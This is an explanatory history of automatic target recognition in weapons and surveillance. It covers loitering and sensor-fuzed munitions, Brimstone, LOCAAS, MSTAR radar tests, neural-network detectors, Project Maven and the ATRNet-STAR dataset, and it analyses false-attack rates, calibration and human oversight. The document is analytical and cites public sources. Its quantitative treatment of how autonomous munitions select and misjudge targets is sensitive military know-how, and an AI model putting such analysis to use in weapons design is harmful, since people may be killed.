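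The search area mattered far more in Kish and colleagues' last example, where the commander has a reported position for the target with a known margin of error. The munition spirals outwards from that position to ten times the standard deviation of the error. With wrong attacks capped at 20 per cent and a fixed threshold, it attacks the target only about 6 per cent of the time. Most of the search covers ground where the target almost certainly isn't, because about 99 per cent of the probability lies within three standard deviations, which is 9 per cent of the area. Performance improved greatly when they let the munition switch off its sensor before reaching the outer part.

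### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a munition with one shot, a single target that is certainly in the area, and look-alikes scattered at random. It also assumes no friendly forces. A friendly tank of the same model as the target is much worse than an ordinary look-alike, because the software will accept it just as often as the real target, however well it recognises tanks. If one such tank is added at a random place in the 50 square kilometres, the munition has a 27 per cent chance of attacking the enemy tank, the same chance of attacking the friendly one, and a 46 per cent chance of attacking a look-alike.

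The assumption of a single target matters just as much. If there are many targets, the munition is likely to find a real one before it attacks a false one. In Jacques's version for this case, the ratio of right to wrong attacks over a large area is $pt$ to $h$, where $t$ is the number of targets per square kilometre. With two tanks per square kilometre, the munition in the example would attack a tank 98 per cent of the time. An armed force could therefore use the munition with some confidence against a Soviet tank army, but would have good reason not to use it against a single launcher hidden among farm lorries.

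Some look-alikes are also more convincing than others, which makes a second munition less useful for checking the first. In an example from Jacques, the software mistakes 10 per cent of look-alikes for targets on average. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5 per cent, because the object is probably one of the more deceptive ones.

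Requiring two munitions to accept an object as a target before they attack can still help. In one of Jacques's simulated cases with many false alarms, this rule raised success from 14 to almost 38 per cent. In another, with few false alarms and a more lethal warhead, it slightly reduced success because the pair rejected too many real targets. Jacques assumed for this comparison that the two munitions' errors were independent, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice.

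### Sensor-fuzed munitions

One response was to build munitions that search very little ground. *21st-Century US Smart Munitions* (Goebel, 2023) describes the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW) as an anti-armour cluster bomb. The bomb carries 40 descendants of the Skeet, the slug-firing submunition from the Assault Breaker programme. Each has only a few seconds of flight to find a vehicle. The United States used the bomb against Iraqi vehicles in 2003.

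The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS use the same principle in artillery shells. Each shell releases two submunitions over the target area. They spin as they fall, so their sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. A submunition that finds no target is designed to destroy itself.

A BONUS submunition can search up to about 32,000 square metres, a circle roughly 100 metres in radius. That is less than a thousandth of the search area planned for LOCAAS. With the same two look-alikes per square kilometre and the same 2 per cent misjudgement rate, it would attack a wrong object about once in 800 searches. Even at ten times that misjudgement rate, it would do so about once in 80. The risk would be much higher on a street full of parked lorries, where one circle might hold a dozen look-alikes.

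As with anti-ship missiles, gunners need a recent, accurate target position. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can leave the small search area while the shell is in the air. Ukrainian gunners have reportedly fired both shells at Russian armour since 2022, and drones have made it easier to find parked vehicles and correct the aim. Published videos mostly show successful strikes, so they do not show how often the submunitions miss or attack the wrong vehicle.

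### Brimstone gains a laser

Britain's Brimstone missile started with a larger search area and later gave a person the option of pointing out the target. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a weapon that fast jets could fire at massed Soviet armour without anyone having to keep a laser on each tank. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, the government cancelled the project in 1990 and restarted it in 1992. The missile entered service in March 2005, according to Army Technology, long after the Soviet army had ceased to exist.

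The original Brimstone uses a high-frequency radar that works through fog, smoke and rain. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that when the crew set the missile's search area, they have to judge whether friendly forces or civilians might be there. The missile reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Missiles fired together can coordinate to avoid hitting the same vehicle.

The RAF could not use this method in Afghanistan. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much the same on radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents, and the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact. This may be consistent with the report that Brimstone can reject a bus. The software may well distinguish a bus from a tank by shape, but insurgents in Afghanistan often drove the same ordinary pickups as farmers, so a truck's shape did not show who was inside.

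In May 2008 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a second seeker, which follows the reflection of a laser. The head of the RAF, Glenn Torpy, confirmed the change in June, and FlightGlobal reported that the new seeker would reduce the risk of targeting errors and of harm to civilians. A person chooses the vehicle and keeps the laser on it, so the missile no longer has to distinguish the target from similar objects.

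Sources give different dates for the new version's first use in combat. FlightGlobal reported in 2011 that it was first used in Afghanistan in 2008, while the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* gives 2009. The later date is more likely for Afghanistan, because the Tornado jets that carried the missile were not due to deploy there until early 2009.

The automatic mode remained in use after the laser was added. During the 2011 war in Libya, NATO found a large group of government armoured vehicles near Sebha, and Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones at them using radar guidance. A mission summary quoted by Defense Media Network describes this as the first salvo of its kind in combat. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the summary says the missiles probably hit others. The conditions were close to those the missile was designed for, with many real targets together and, as far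 as the crews knew, few civilian vehicles among them.

The manufacturer, MBDA, reported a success rate above 98 per cent for the missile in Afghanistan and Libya. This is weak evidence for automatic recognition. Until the attack near Sebha, crews had fired the missiles singly with laser guidance, so a person had chosen each target. MBDA also did not explain in its announcement what it counted as a success.

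MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) still lists both methods. Crews can use the laser alone against stationary targets that reflect little radar, combine laser and radar against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, or fire at several targets at once without guiding the missiles after launch.

### A person joins LOCAAS

Soon after LOCAAS destroyed a target on its own, planners decided to add human control because the Air Force questioned the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting, according to FlightGlobal's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop*. The next phase cost $13 million and added a two-way data link, through which the munition could send its laser pictures to a ground station before attacking. Planners also wanted to see what the link could offer under different rules of engagement.

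In the earlier example, the software would accept about two look-alikes over the full 50 square kilometres, so an operator checking its reports would have only two or three to judge in twelve and a half minutes. If the operator approved every real target and rejected nine in ten false ones, the formula gives an 82 per cent chance of attacking the right target, up from 39 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a wrong attack, down from 60 per cent. A real operator would do worse if the picture was poor or the link failed, and people had often misidentified vehicles in the Army's tests of the 1990s.

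Lockheed Martin tested the link in flight over Florida on 21 October 2005. According to SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), the test included an operator and a successful redirection of the munition. *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) describes a further aim, for one operator to supervise several munitions and also use them for surveillance. Each extra munition would add to the reports the operator had to check.

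The Air Force never bought LOCAAS. In the CSBA history, written shortly before the project ended in 2007, Watts attributes LOCAAS's poor prospects mainly to senior officers' reluctance to accept a truly autonomous weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen also report that autonomy contributed to the cancellation, but they cite Watts for the Air Force's reluctance, so the two accounts are not independent.

Reluctance to trust software cannot be the whole explanation, because the data link had already given the Air Force a version with a person in control, and it did not buy that either. Some evidence does support Watts, who thought the recognition software had been surprisingly successful. The estimated price had also risen from $33,000 to $75,000 per munition, but was still far below that of a cruise missile.

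He also describes the reluctance as cultural and says it extends even to "an area as small as 50 square kilometers", though that is a large area for a single-shot munition. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported five successful flights by late 2005, one of them with a live warhead. To be 95 per cent confident that the software misjudges fewer than 2 per cent of look-alikes, testers would need to show it about 150 representative look-alikes without an error. They could collect those cases by carrying the seeker on an aircraft, as Jacques recommended, but five successful flights were far too few to justify letting the munition search 50 square kilometres alone.

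## What tests on radar images showed, 1995 to 2011

Testing recognition software on recorded images is much cheaper than flying munitions such as LOCAAS, because researchers can run thousands of images through the software without launching anything. For land vehicles, they have most often used images from Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), a US radar programme of the 1990s.

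### Pictures made from echoes

An aircraft's radar is good at measuring distance. If one object is 30 centimetres further away than another, its echo arrives two billionths of a second later, and fast electronics can separate the two. Separating objects that are side by side is harder, because the beam spreads. With a wavelength of three centimetres and an antenna one metre wide, the beam is about 300 metres wide at ten kilometres, so a column of tanks could fit inside it.

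A longer antenna would give a narrower beam, but no aircraft could carry one long enough. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) gets the same effect by moving. The aircraft sends out pulses as it flies and records every echo, and a computer combines the echoes as if they had all reached one antenna as long as that stretch of the flight path. The smallest sideways gap it can then resolve is about

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda R}{2L}$$

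where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $R$ the distance to the target and $L$ the length of the flight path used. In the example above, 500 metres of flight gives a resolution of 30 centimetres.

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the radar's advantages for an armed force. The radar works from far away, by day and night and in almost any weather, though its emissions reveal its position. It also doesn't depend on whether a tank's engine is warm, a difference that had caused so much trouble in infrared.

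In a radar image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it. The points are strong echoes from corners and from flat plates that face the radar, while sloping plates reflect the pulse away. When the tank turns, some points vanish and others appear.

Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, attributes part of this change to the way radar echoes combine. When several surfaces lie within one small patch of the image, their echoes strengthen or cancel each other depending on their exact distances from the radar. A turn of a few degrees can therefore rearrange the bright and dark spots while hardly altering the tank's outline. Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, followed the 40 brightest points on a real T-72 and found that very few persisted continuously through a turn of even five degrees. Radar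 therefore removed the problem of changing heat patterns but made the viewing angle matter more.

### The MSTAR programme

DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran MSTAR. Its recogniser was model-based, so it compared each radar image with a prediction instead of a stored picture. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes the expected advantage over software that uses stored pictures, which can cope only with situations somebody has recorded. A model can also predict the effect of a turned turret or an unfamiliar angle.

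The programme needed images of known vehicles to test this. In 1995 and 1996, Sandia National Laboratories flew a radar past parked vehicles and imaged them from all sides at several depression angles, the angles at which the radar points below horizontal. The government later released some of the images. Each shows a single vehicle near the centre, measures 128 by 128 pixels and has a resolution of one foot (about 30 centimetres).

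Researchers usually work with ten types from this public set. Nine are Soviet-designed:

- the T-62 and T-72 tanks
- the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 armoured vehicles, which carry troops or scouts
- the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer
- the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun
- the ZIL-131 truck

The tenth is an American bulldozer, the D7.

In the standard test, developers train their software on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. With one vehicle of each type, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's counts add up to 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images, and the same ten vehicles appear in both sets. The commonly used dataset contains only one vehicle for eight of the types, so developers can't use it to test whether their software recognises a second T-62, for example.

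Researchers call this arrangement standard operating conditions. Extended operating conditions are meant to be closer to a battlefield. For these, Keydel and colleagues list larger changes in viewing angle, moving parts such as turrets, different external equipment, differences between vehicles of the same type, and vehicles that are partly hidden. In a common version of the angle test, researchers still train the software at about 17 degrees but test it on three of the vehicle types at 30 and 45 degrees.

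### Turned turrets, extra fuel drums and hidden hulls

Jones and Bhanu, at the University of California, Riverside, tested their own method under several of these conditions. For each vehicle at each degree of direction, their software stored the positions and strengths of the brightest points. It then examined pairs of the brightest points in a new image, and every pair that matched a stored vehicle and direction added to that vehicle's votes. With 38 points there are 703 pairs, so a turned turret can change many of them and still leave plenty of matching pairs on the hull.

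Researchers stored radar images of a T-72 and a ZSU-23-4 with their turrets facing forwards, then tested the software on images of the same two vehicles with their turrets turned. Only about one point in six stayed in exactly the same pixel, although more than half stayed within one pixel. The software still identified the vehicle correctly in all 192 images when it had to choose between the two.

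The researchers then tested the software on images of a BRDM-2, a small wheeled scout car that was not in the library. The software classified it as a T-72 every time. To prevent this, they added a rule that labeled a vehicle "unknown" if the winning match had too few votes. With this rule, the software rejected only two of the 192 real targets, but it still accepted 32 of 254 images of the scout car as a tank.

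Different vehicles of the same type were harder to recognise than vehicles with turned turrets. Two T-72s may differ in their fuel drums, searchlights and tool boxes, all of which reflect radar. In *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models*, Bhanu and Jones stored models of one T-72, one BMP-2 and two other types of vehicle, then tested the software on other T-72s and BMP-2s. The table compares these results with those of the turret test.

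| Test | Known types named correctly | Unknown scout car accepted as a known type |
|---|---|---|
| Turret turned, must choose between two types | 100% | 100% |
| Turret turned, may answer "unknown" | 99% | 13% |
| Different vehicle, must choose among four types | 94% | 100% |
| Different vehicle, may answer "unknown" | 78% | 28% |

The 100 per cent figures in the last column are for software that had to choose a known type and so couldn't reject any image. In the last row, the software called most of the vehicles it missed "unknown" and gave the wrong type for only 11 of 415. A soldier might prefer an "unknown" to a wrong type. But the software also accepted more than a quarter of the images of a vehicle it hadn't been trained on, and lowering that rate would have made it miss even more of the real targets.

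No radar images of vehicles partly hidden by trees or walls were publicly available, so the same researchers simulated them. They deleted bright points from one side of the vehicle and scattered the same number at random over the image. With 70 per cent of the points replaced, the software still correctly identified which of four vehicles was shown in 3,410 of 3,420 images.

This result is only limited evidence that the software could recognise vehicles under trees, because the test images were altered copies of images already in the library, so the remaining points matched perfectly. A vehicle under real branches would differ from the stored one in many other ways. The scout car in this test was also partly hidden. The researchers estimated that to reject one in full view, they would have to raise the threshold so far that the software could recognise targets only if they were no more than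 about half hidden.

Jones and Bhanu also chose the number of points and the vote threshold that worked best on these same images. Their percentages are therefore close to the best the method could do, and a user who had to choose the settings before seeing the enemy's vehicles should expect lower percentages.

### Why ten vehicles are not a landscape

The standard test leaves out most of the work of finding a target. Someone has already found the vehicle, centered it in the image and made sure that it is one of the ten types, so the software only has to identify which type it is.

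The standard test can't measure how often software mistakes empty ground for a target, because every image in the test contains a target. A weapon or a surveillance aircraft has to search a whole landscape, nearly all of it without targets. If each test image covers a square about 30 metres across, one square kilometre contains about 1,100 such squares, and the 50 square kilometres planned for LOCAAS would contain more than 50,000. Software that mistook one empty square in a thousand for a tank would report more than 50 tanks that weren't there.

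Adding more vehicles to the library has limited benefit. Dudgeon writes that developers may not know enough about an object that could be mistaken for a target to model it, and may not have enough images of it to learn from. Developers can list an enemy's tanks, but not every tractor, container and pile of scrap metal in a country. Dudgeon also found that the usual statistical descriptions of the background worked reasonably well for uniform ground but were generally inadequate for areas with many man-made objects.

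Dudgeon objected to people asking when "the ATR problem" would be solved, because it was many problems of very different difficulty. Software could already find a target with a known signature on uniform ground, if the target stood out well and covered at least 50 to 100 pixels. At MSTAR's resolution, a T-72 covers well over 200, so lack of detail was not the main obstacle in these images. The difficulty was how much both targets and backgrounds varied. Dudgeon also warned that testing software on a large collection of images may reveal little about situations missing from the collection.

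### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Even the scores on the ten vehicles may be too high. For example, if the T-62 stood on rough gravel and the truck on short grass in both the training and the test images, software could learn to identify the T-62 by the gravel. It would then do very well in the test but fail as soon as the tank drove onto the grass.

Researchers can check for this by removing the vehicle from each image and giving the software only the background. If the background contains no clue, software choosing among ten types should be right about 10 per cent of the time. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report that recognition rates on MSTAR images can remain high with the target absent. They attribute this to a strong correlation between the backgrounds and count it among the dataset's major flaws.

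The result shows that a recogniser could use clues in the ground around the vehicle, but not that every recogniser does. For example, Jones and Bhanu's software first separated the bright object from its surroundings and used only points inside its boundary, which should have removed most of those clues. Software that learns from whole images lacks this safeguard. When other researchers later covered parts of MSTAR-type images to see what a neural network was using, the vehicle and the ground around it each affected the answer more than the vehicle's shadow did.

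Some developers crop the images to remove the ground. But they crop to different sizes, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out that some ground may remain, which makes the scores hard to compare. Imaging the same vehicles again on different ground would be a better test, because the software could not then raise its score by recognizing the ground.

Comparison is difficult for other reasons too. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones. Developers can also see the test images beforehand and adjust their software until it does well on them, which an army can't do with images from a future battle. Still, more than half of the research on recognising targets in radar images relies on MSTAR, largely because there have been so few alternatives.

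### Data that universities could not see

Better images existed, but most were secret. In his 2011 review, Ratches treats this secrecy as one of the two main reasons for slow progress, along with the difficulty of the task. US military laboratories recorded many infrared images of threat vehicles without much trouble, but the images were typically classified, as were the details of the sensors that took them. A university with foreign students could not obtain the images to design or test software.

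Academic researchers therefore used whatever data they had, which in Ratches's field often showed civilian cars on American highways. He thought it extremely difficult, "if not impossible", to predict from such work how software would perform in a war. The secrecy also kept researchers in government, industry and universities from freely exchanging results, so someone with a promising idea might never learn why it failed on real targets.

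Artificial images avoided the problem of secrecy, but results from them did not always match those from real images. In an infrared test that Ratches had helped with, the software detected about as many targets in artificial images as in real ones, but its false-alarm rate was very different. He suspected the backgrounds, because that is where false alarms arise. Jones and Bhanu found a similar mismatch with radar. In simulated images, 48 per cent of a vehicle's bright points stayed in exactly the same place when its turret turned or its missile was raised, compared with 16.5 per cent in real ones. A developer who relied on the simulation would have thought the task much easier than it was.

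By 2011 the military had released more than 300 gigabytes of infrared and ordinary images of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people, taken with unclassified sensors. Researchers could buy the collection for a few hundred dollars. Ratches welcomed it as a significant step but noted that it covered only one scenario.

Some arguments would have remained even with access to secret data, because nobody can collect images of every vehicle in all conditions, so somebody has to choose a sample. Ratches writes that government testers and the companies whose software they were testing usually disagreed about whether the sample was good enough. A Defense Department working group tried to agree on standard sets of problems, so that testers could at least compare different programs on the same images.

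### The verdict of 2011

Ratches judged the available performance "largely deficient compared to the requirements". He was writing mainly about the Army's ground-based infrared sensors, so his judgment does not apply directly to radar images taken from aircraft. However, he attributes the poor performance to changing target signatures and backgrounds full of similar objects, and the same causes appear in the MSTAR experiments. Recognition and identification were also much less reliable than detection.

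The requirements had risen as well. During the Cold War, software that could detect a tank and recognise it as one would have been enough for a gunner. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers also needed to know whether a person they could already see meant to attack them. Ratches calls identifying intent one of the most difficult tasks, and he writes that the demands on the technology had grown faster than its abilities. Some of the deficiency therefore came from requiring software to identify intent, which a sharper picture of a person may not reveal.

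The Army had previously concentrated on finding targets for the Comanche, a helicopter it cancelled in 2004. By 2011 the most important use was long-term surveillance, which was an easier need to meet. The software compares new images of a place with earlier ones and reports what has moved, appeared or gone, such as freshly dug earth beside a road, which might mean a buried bomb. It doesn't have to identify the object, because an analyst can look at it and decide what it is.

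Ratches expected this kind of aided recognition to mature sooner than fully automatic recognition, which he thought might take a long time or prove impossible. Tests had shown that a person using software could find targets about ten times faster than a person alone.

He did not expect better sensors to solve the problem, because sensors were already "pushing the limits of physics". He suggested that networks could help, for example by letting a tank's computer check a doubtful image against engine noise picked up by a microphone. He also hoped for new ideas from universities and suggested several sources, including research on the eye and brain and methods that recognise an object from its visible parts. He mentioned neural networks only in a list of methods that developers had already tried.

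## Neural networks and recognition outside the training data, since 2012

In 2012, the year after Ratches published his review, a neural network from the University of Toronto won by a wide margin in ImageNet, the leading contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its developers had used graphics processors to train it on more than a million labelled photographs. Developers of target recognition soon adopted the method, but they had far fewer labelled images.

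### How a network learns its own features

In the classical recognition chain, engineers decided what to measure, such as the ratio of a vehicle's length to its height. A neural network instead learns what to measure during training. Its first layer holds small grids of numbers called filters. The software slides each filter across the image, multiplies each number by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. A filter with positive numbers on the left and negative numbers on the right gives a large total wherever a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, so it detects edges of that kind. The next layer applies its own filters to these totals and can respond to combinations of edges, such as the outline of a wheel. Later layers respond to combinations of parts, and the last layer gives one number for each type of target.

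The numbers in the filters, called weights, start out random. During training, the software runs a labelled image through the network and calculates a penalty, usually

$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the score, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to the correct type. A score of 0.2 brings a penalty of 1.6, and a score of 0.9 a penalty of only 0.1. The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for thousands or millions of images.

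Engineers supply only the images and their labels. The network learns any difference in the images that separates the labels, whether in the vehicle or in the ground around it.

Neural networks now score about 99 per cent in the standard test on MSTAR, a set of 1990s radar images of ten vehicles. But the training and test images show the same vehicles from nearly the same angle, so the score does not measure how well networks would do on other images.

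### A box, a class and a score

A classifier assigns one type to a whole image. An object detector searches a larger image and produces a list, in which each entry has a box around an object, a class such as "truck", and a score such as 0.87. Testers check the box by comparing it with one that a person has drawn:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

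A detection often counts as correct if the predicted box and the labelled box overlap by at least 0.5, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and one lies 10 pixels to the side of the other, the overlap is 0.6 and the detection counts. At 15 pixels, the overlap is 0.45 and the detection fails. Users then set a threshold for the detector's confidence score, with the same trade-off between missed targets and false alarms as in older systems.

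The score looks like a probability, but it comes from a formula that compares the known classes only with each other. Classifiers usually compute it as

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw output for class $i$. Suppose a network knows tanks, trucks and buses, and its raw outputs for an image are 5, 2 and 1. The score for "tank" is then 0.94. Now suppose someone shows it a combine harvester, which matches all three classes less well, and the outputs are 3, 0 and −1. The score for "tank" is again 0.94, because the formula depends only on the differences between the outputs. The scores always add up to 1, so a harvester has to be one of the three.

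Like those of the older statistical classifiers, a network's scores depend on the mix of vehicles in its training images. If half of those vehicles were tanks, a vehicle with a tank score of 0.9 might be a tank only 8 per cent of the time in a valley with 99 trucks for every tank.

Engineers call a network calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it gives a score of 0.9. To measure how far it falls short, they sort its answers into groups by score and average the gaps:

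$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number. A common correction is to divide the raw outputs by a constant, which makes the scores less extreme. Dividing by 2 in the example lowers the score for "tank" from 0.94 to 0.74, but it lowers the score for the harvester by the same amount. Engineers also choose the constant using labelled images from conditions they know.

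### The Air Force test of 2021

In the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, American Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its estimate of its own accuracy was 90 per cent. Military Times dates his account to 2021.

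If every answer had a score of 0.9, the calibration error would be 65 percentage points. Simpson gave rounded figures in a talk and didn't say how many images the testers used or how they counted correct answers. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so his account doesn't show how much the change in angle alone hurt performance.

Simpson blamed the training data, which probably explains the low accuracy but explains the system's confidence less fully. No army can collect every view of an enemy's missiles in advance, and an ordinary confidence score includes no term that lowers it when an image is unlike the training images.

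### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that by the end of 2017 the team had sent its software to Somalia, where special operations troops found it useless and disconnected it. The software later became more helpful, and during one raid it marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

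Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure, about 80 per cent accuracy one week after combat trials began. Trajectory describes a deployment to the Middle East and Kraus describes one to Somalia, so the two figures may come from different footage. They may also measure different things. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 other objects, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but most of its detections are wrong.

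The best-known comparison with people comes from Bloomberg. As the Kyiv Independent reports it, soldiers using various kinds of images correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's figure dropped to 30 per cent. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These figures describe earlier versions of the software, and none of the reports explains how testers chose the images.

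Developers could correct some of these failures by retraining the models. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that in early 2022 the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models overnight. By May, according to Kraus, an American headquarters was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine.

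SIPRI found in 2017 that recognition software could not learn new signatures once armed forces had deployed it. Maven's models didn't learn by themselves either. People gathered and labelled the pictures, and training one model might take 10,000 of them. A force that fights in one place for months can supply that many, but not on the first day of a war somewhere new.

A person reviews Maven's detections and is supposed to catch the remaining errors. One officer told Manson that he accepted the software's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At 60 per cent accuracy, working this way would let through a great many mistakes, though it would be reasonable if the detections were nearly always right.

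### Forty vehicles in five kinds of place

Public research on radar images had depended on MSTAR for so long partly because flying a radar over known vehicles is expensive. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) calls larger, less biased datasets crucial for better algorithms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to provide such a dataset in *ATRNet-STAR*. They work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and their contractors used a drone to image 40 types of civilian car, bus and truck in a city, a factory and a wood, and on two kinds of open ground. The radar pointed down at four angles between 15 and 60 degrees, with a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres. The project took nearly two years.

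Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct images.

In the easiest test, Liu and colleagues divided the images at random into a training set and a test set. In the others, they trained networks under one set of conditions and tested them under another. The table gives results for the best of the ten networks in each test and for SARATR-X, which members of the same team had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

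| What changes between training and testing | SARATR-X | Best of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random division) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio wave) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Downward angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Direction the vehicle faces, from a 60-degree range to the rest | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Place, from open ground to city, factory and wood | 19.5% | 33.6% |

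A change in the radar signal harmed recognition much less than a change of angle or place. An army should therefore have less trouble with recognition when it buys a new radar than when it moves to a new battlefield.

Detectors, which also had to find the vehicles, performed worse in new places too. Their highest average precision, a measure that combines missed vehicles and false alarms, fell from 95.5 with the random division to 37.2.

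The 96 per cent figure is probably too high, because a random division can put one of two almost identical images, taken from neighbouring directions, in the training set and the other in the test set. Conditions were also easier in some ways than on a battlefield. The contractors flew mostly on dry nights with light wind, kept the vehicles apart, and could not label some that were heavily hidden. The results therefore don't cover heavy rain or snow, and there were no military vehicles or crews trying to hide.

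### The ground around the vehicle

Shaya wanted to know how much of these scores came from the vehicles. He trained a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, on three versions of the images: the whole image, the image with a square over the vehicle blacked out, and the image with everything outside that square blacked out.

On MSTAR, the network still reached 73.3 per cent accuracy when given only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge of the image, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This result measures the flaw that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf had described in MSTAR. The new dataset has the same flaw, although it covers five kinds of place.

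| Version of the ATRNet-STAR images | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle blacked out | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Everything but the vehicle blacked out | 87.3% | 30.8% |

At shallow angles, the radar shadow of a tall truck can be longer than the truck and may extend beyond the blacked-out square, so some of the 63.3 per cent may come from the shadow. Most of it probably comes from the ground, because a shadow should still have helped somewhat in new places, where the figure fell almost to the level of guessing.

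The ground in the images helped the network in familiar places but hurt its performance in new ones, where it did better when Shaya removed the ground. A shortage of training images can't explain this, because the same network was right 96.8 per cent of the time on other images from the places where it had trained.

He also tested SARATR-X, on the theory that a network pretrained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle than one pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle blacked out, it scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt, so it relied on the ground even more. Its score on whole images was about the same, so a buyer who looked only at that score would not notice the difference.

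### Angles and objects missing from the library

Shaya next varied the downward angle while keeping the number of training images constant. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent when tested at that angle. At other angles, accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57 per cent with a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. The worst result was 22 per cent, for a network trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60. Simpson gave a similar figure for a different sensor, which makes it more plausible that the angle was a large part of the Air Force's problem.

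Training at more angles did not help unless the extra angles were close to the test angle. A network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71 per cent when tested at 45 degrees. A network trained on the same number of images, half of them from 15 degrees, scored 64 per cent because it had fewer images from the more useful angle. An army with many more images of each vehicle might get a different result.

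A real library is likely to have gaps, with some vehicles recorded from every angle and others from only a few. Shaya imitated this by training a network on all 40 types at 15 degrees, but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the network recognised those 30 types 69 per cent of the time and the other ten only 9 per cent of the time, down from 22 per cent when it was trained without any images at 60 degrees. It assigned almost 90 per cent of the images of those ten types to one of the 30 better-recorded types. The network had apparently learned to associate the look of a steep image with those 30 types.

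Shaya calls these errors confident, but he recorded which types the network chose, not the scores it gave them. The errors would be dangerous in practice whatever the scores, because users who saw the network do well at 60 degrees on most vehicles would have little reason to suspect that it was nearly always wrong about the rest.

A vehicle missing from the library is a harder problem, because every known type is a wrong answer. Developers can train the network on an extra class called "other", or compare the network's internal measurements of a new object with those of its training images and reject the object if they differ too much. Both methods need a threshold, so they also reject some real targets. Older software had the same difficulty when Bhanu and Jones let it label objects "unknown".

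Shaya suggests a simpler check for missing angles. The radar's angle is always known, so the software can look up the nearest angle at which it has images of each type, and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A munition flying alone has no analyst, so it would have to skip the object, which might be its target.

### Pretraining and simulated images

Labelled radar images are scarce, but unlabelled ones are easier to get. In pretraining, developers hide parts of each unlabelled image and train a network to fill them in. They then use a small labelled set to train it to recognise types of target.

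Radar makes this harder because its images contain speckle, a random grain that comes from overlapping echoes. The brightness of a pixel is roughly

$$x = s\,n$$

where $s$ is the true strength of the reflection and $n$ is a random factor that averages 1. If $s$ is 100 and $n$ typically varies by a quarter, even a perfect prediction of $s$ will be off by about 25. A network that has to predict the exact pixels is partly trying to predict noise.

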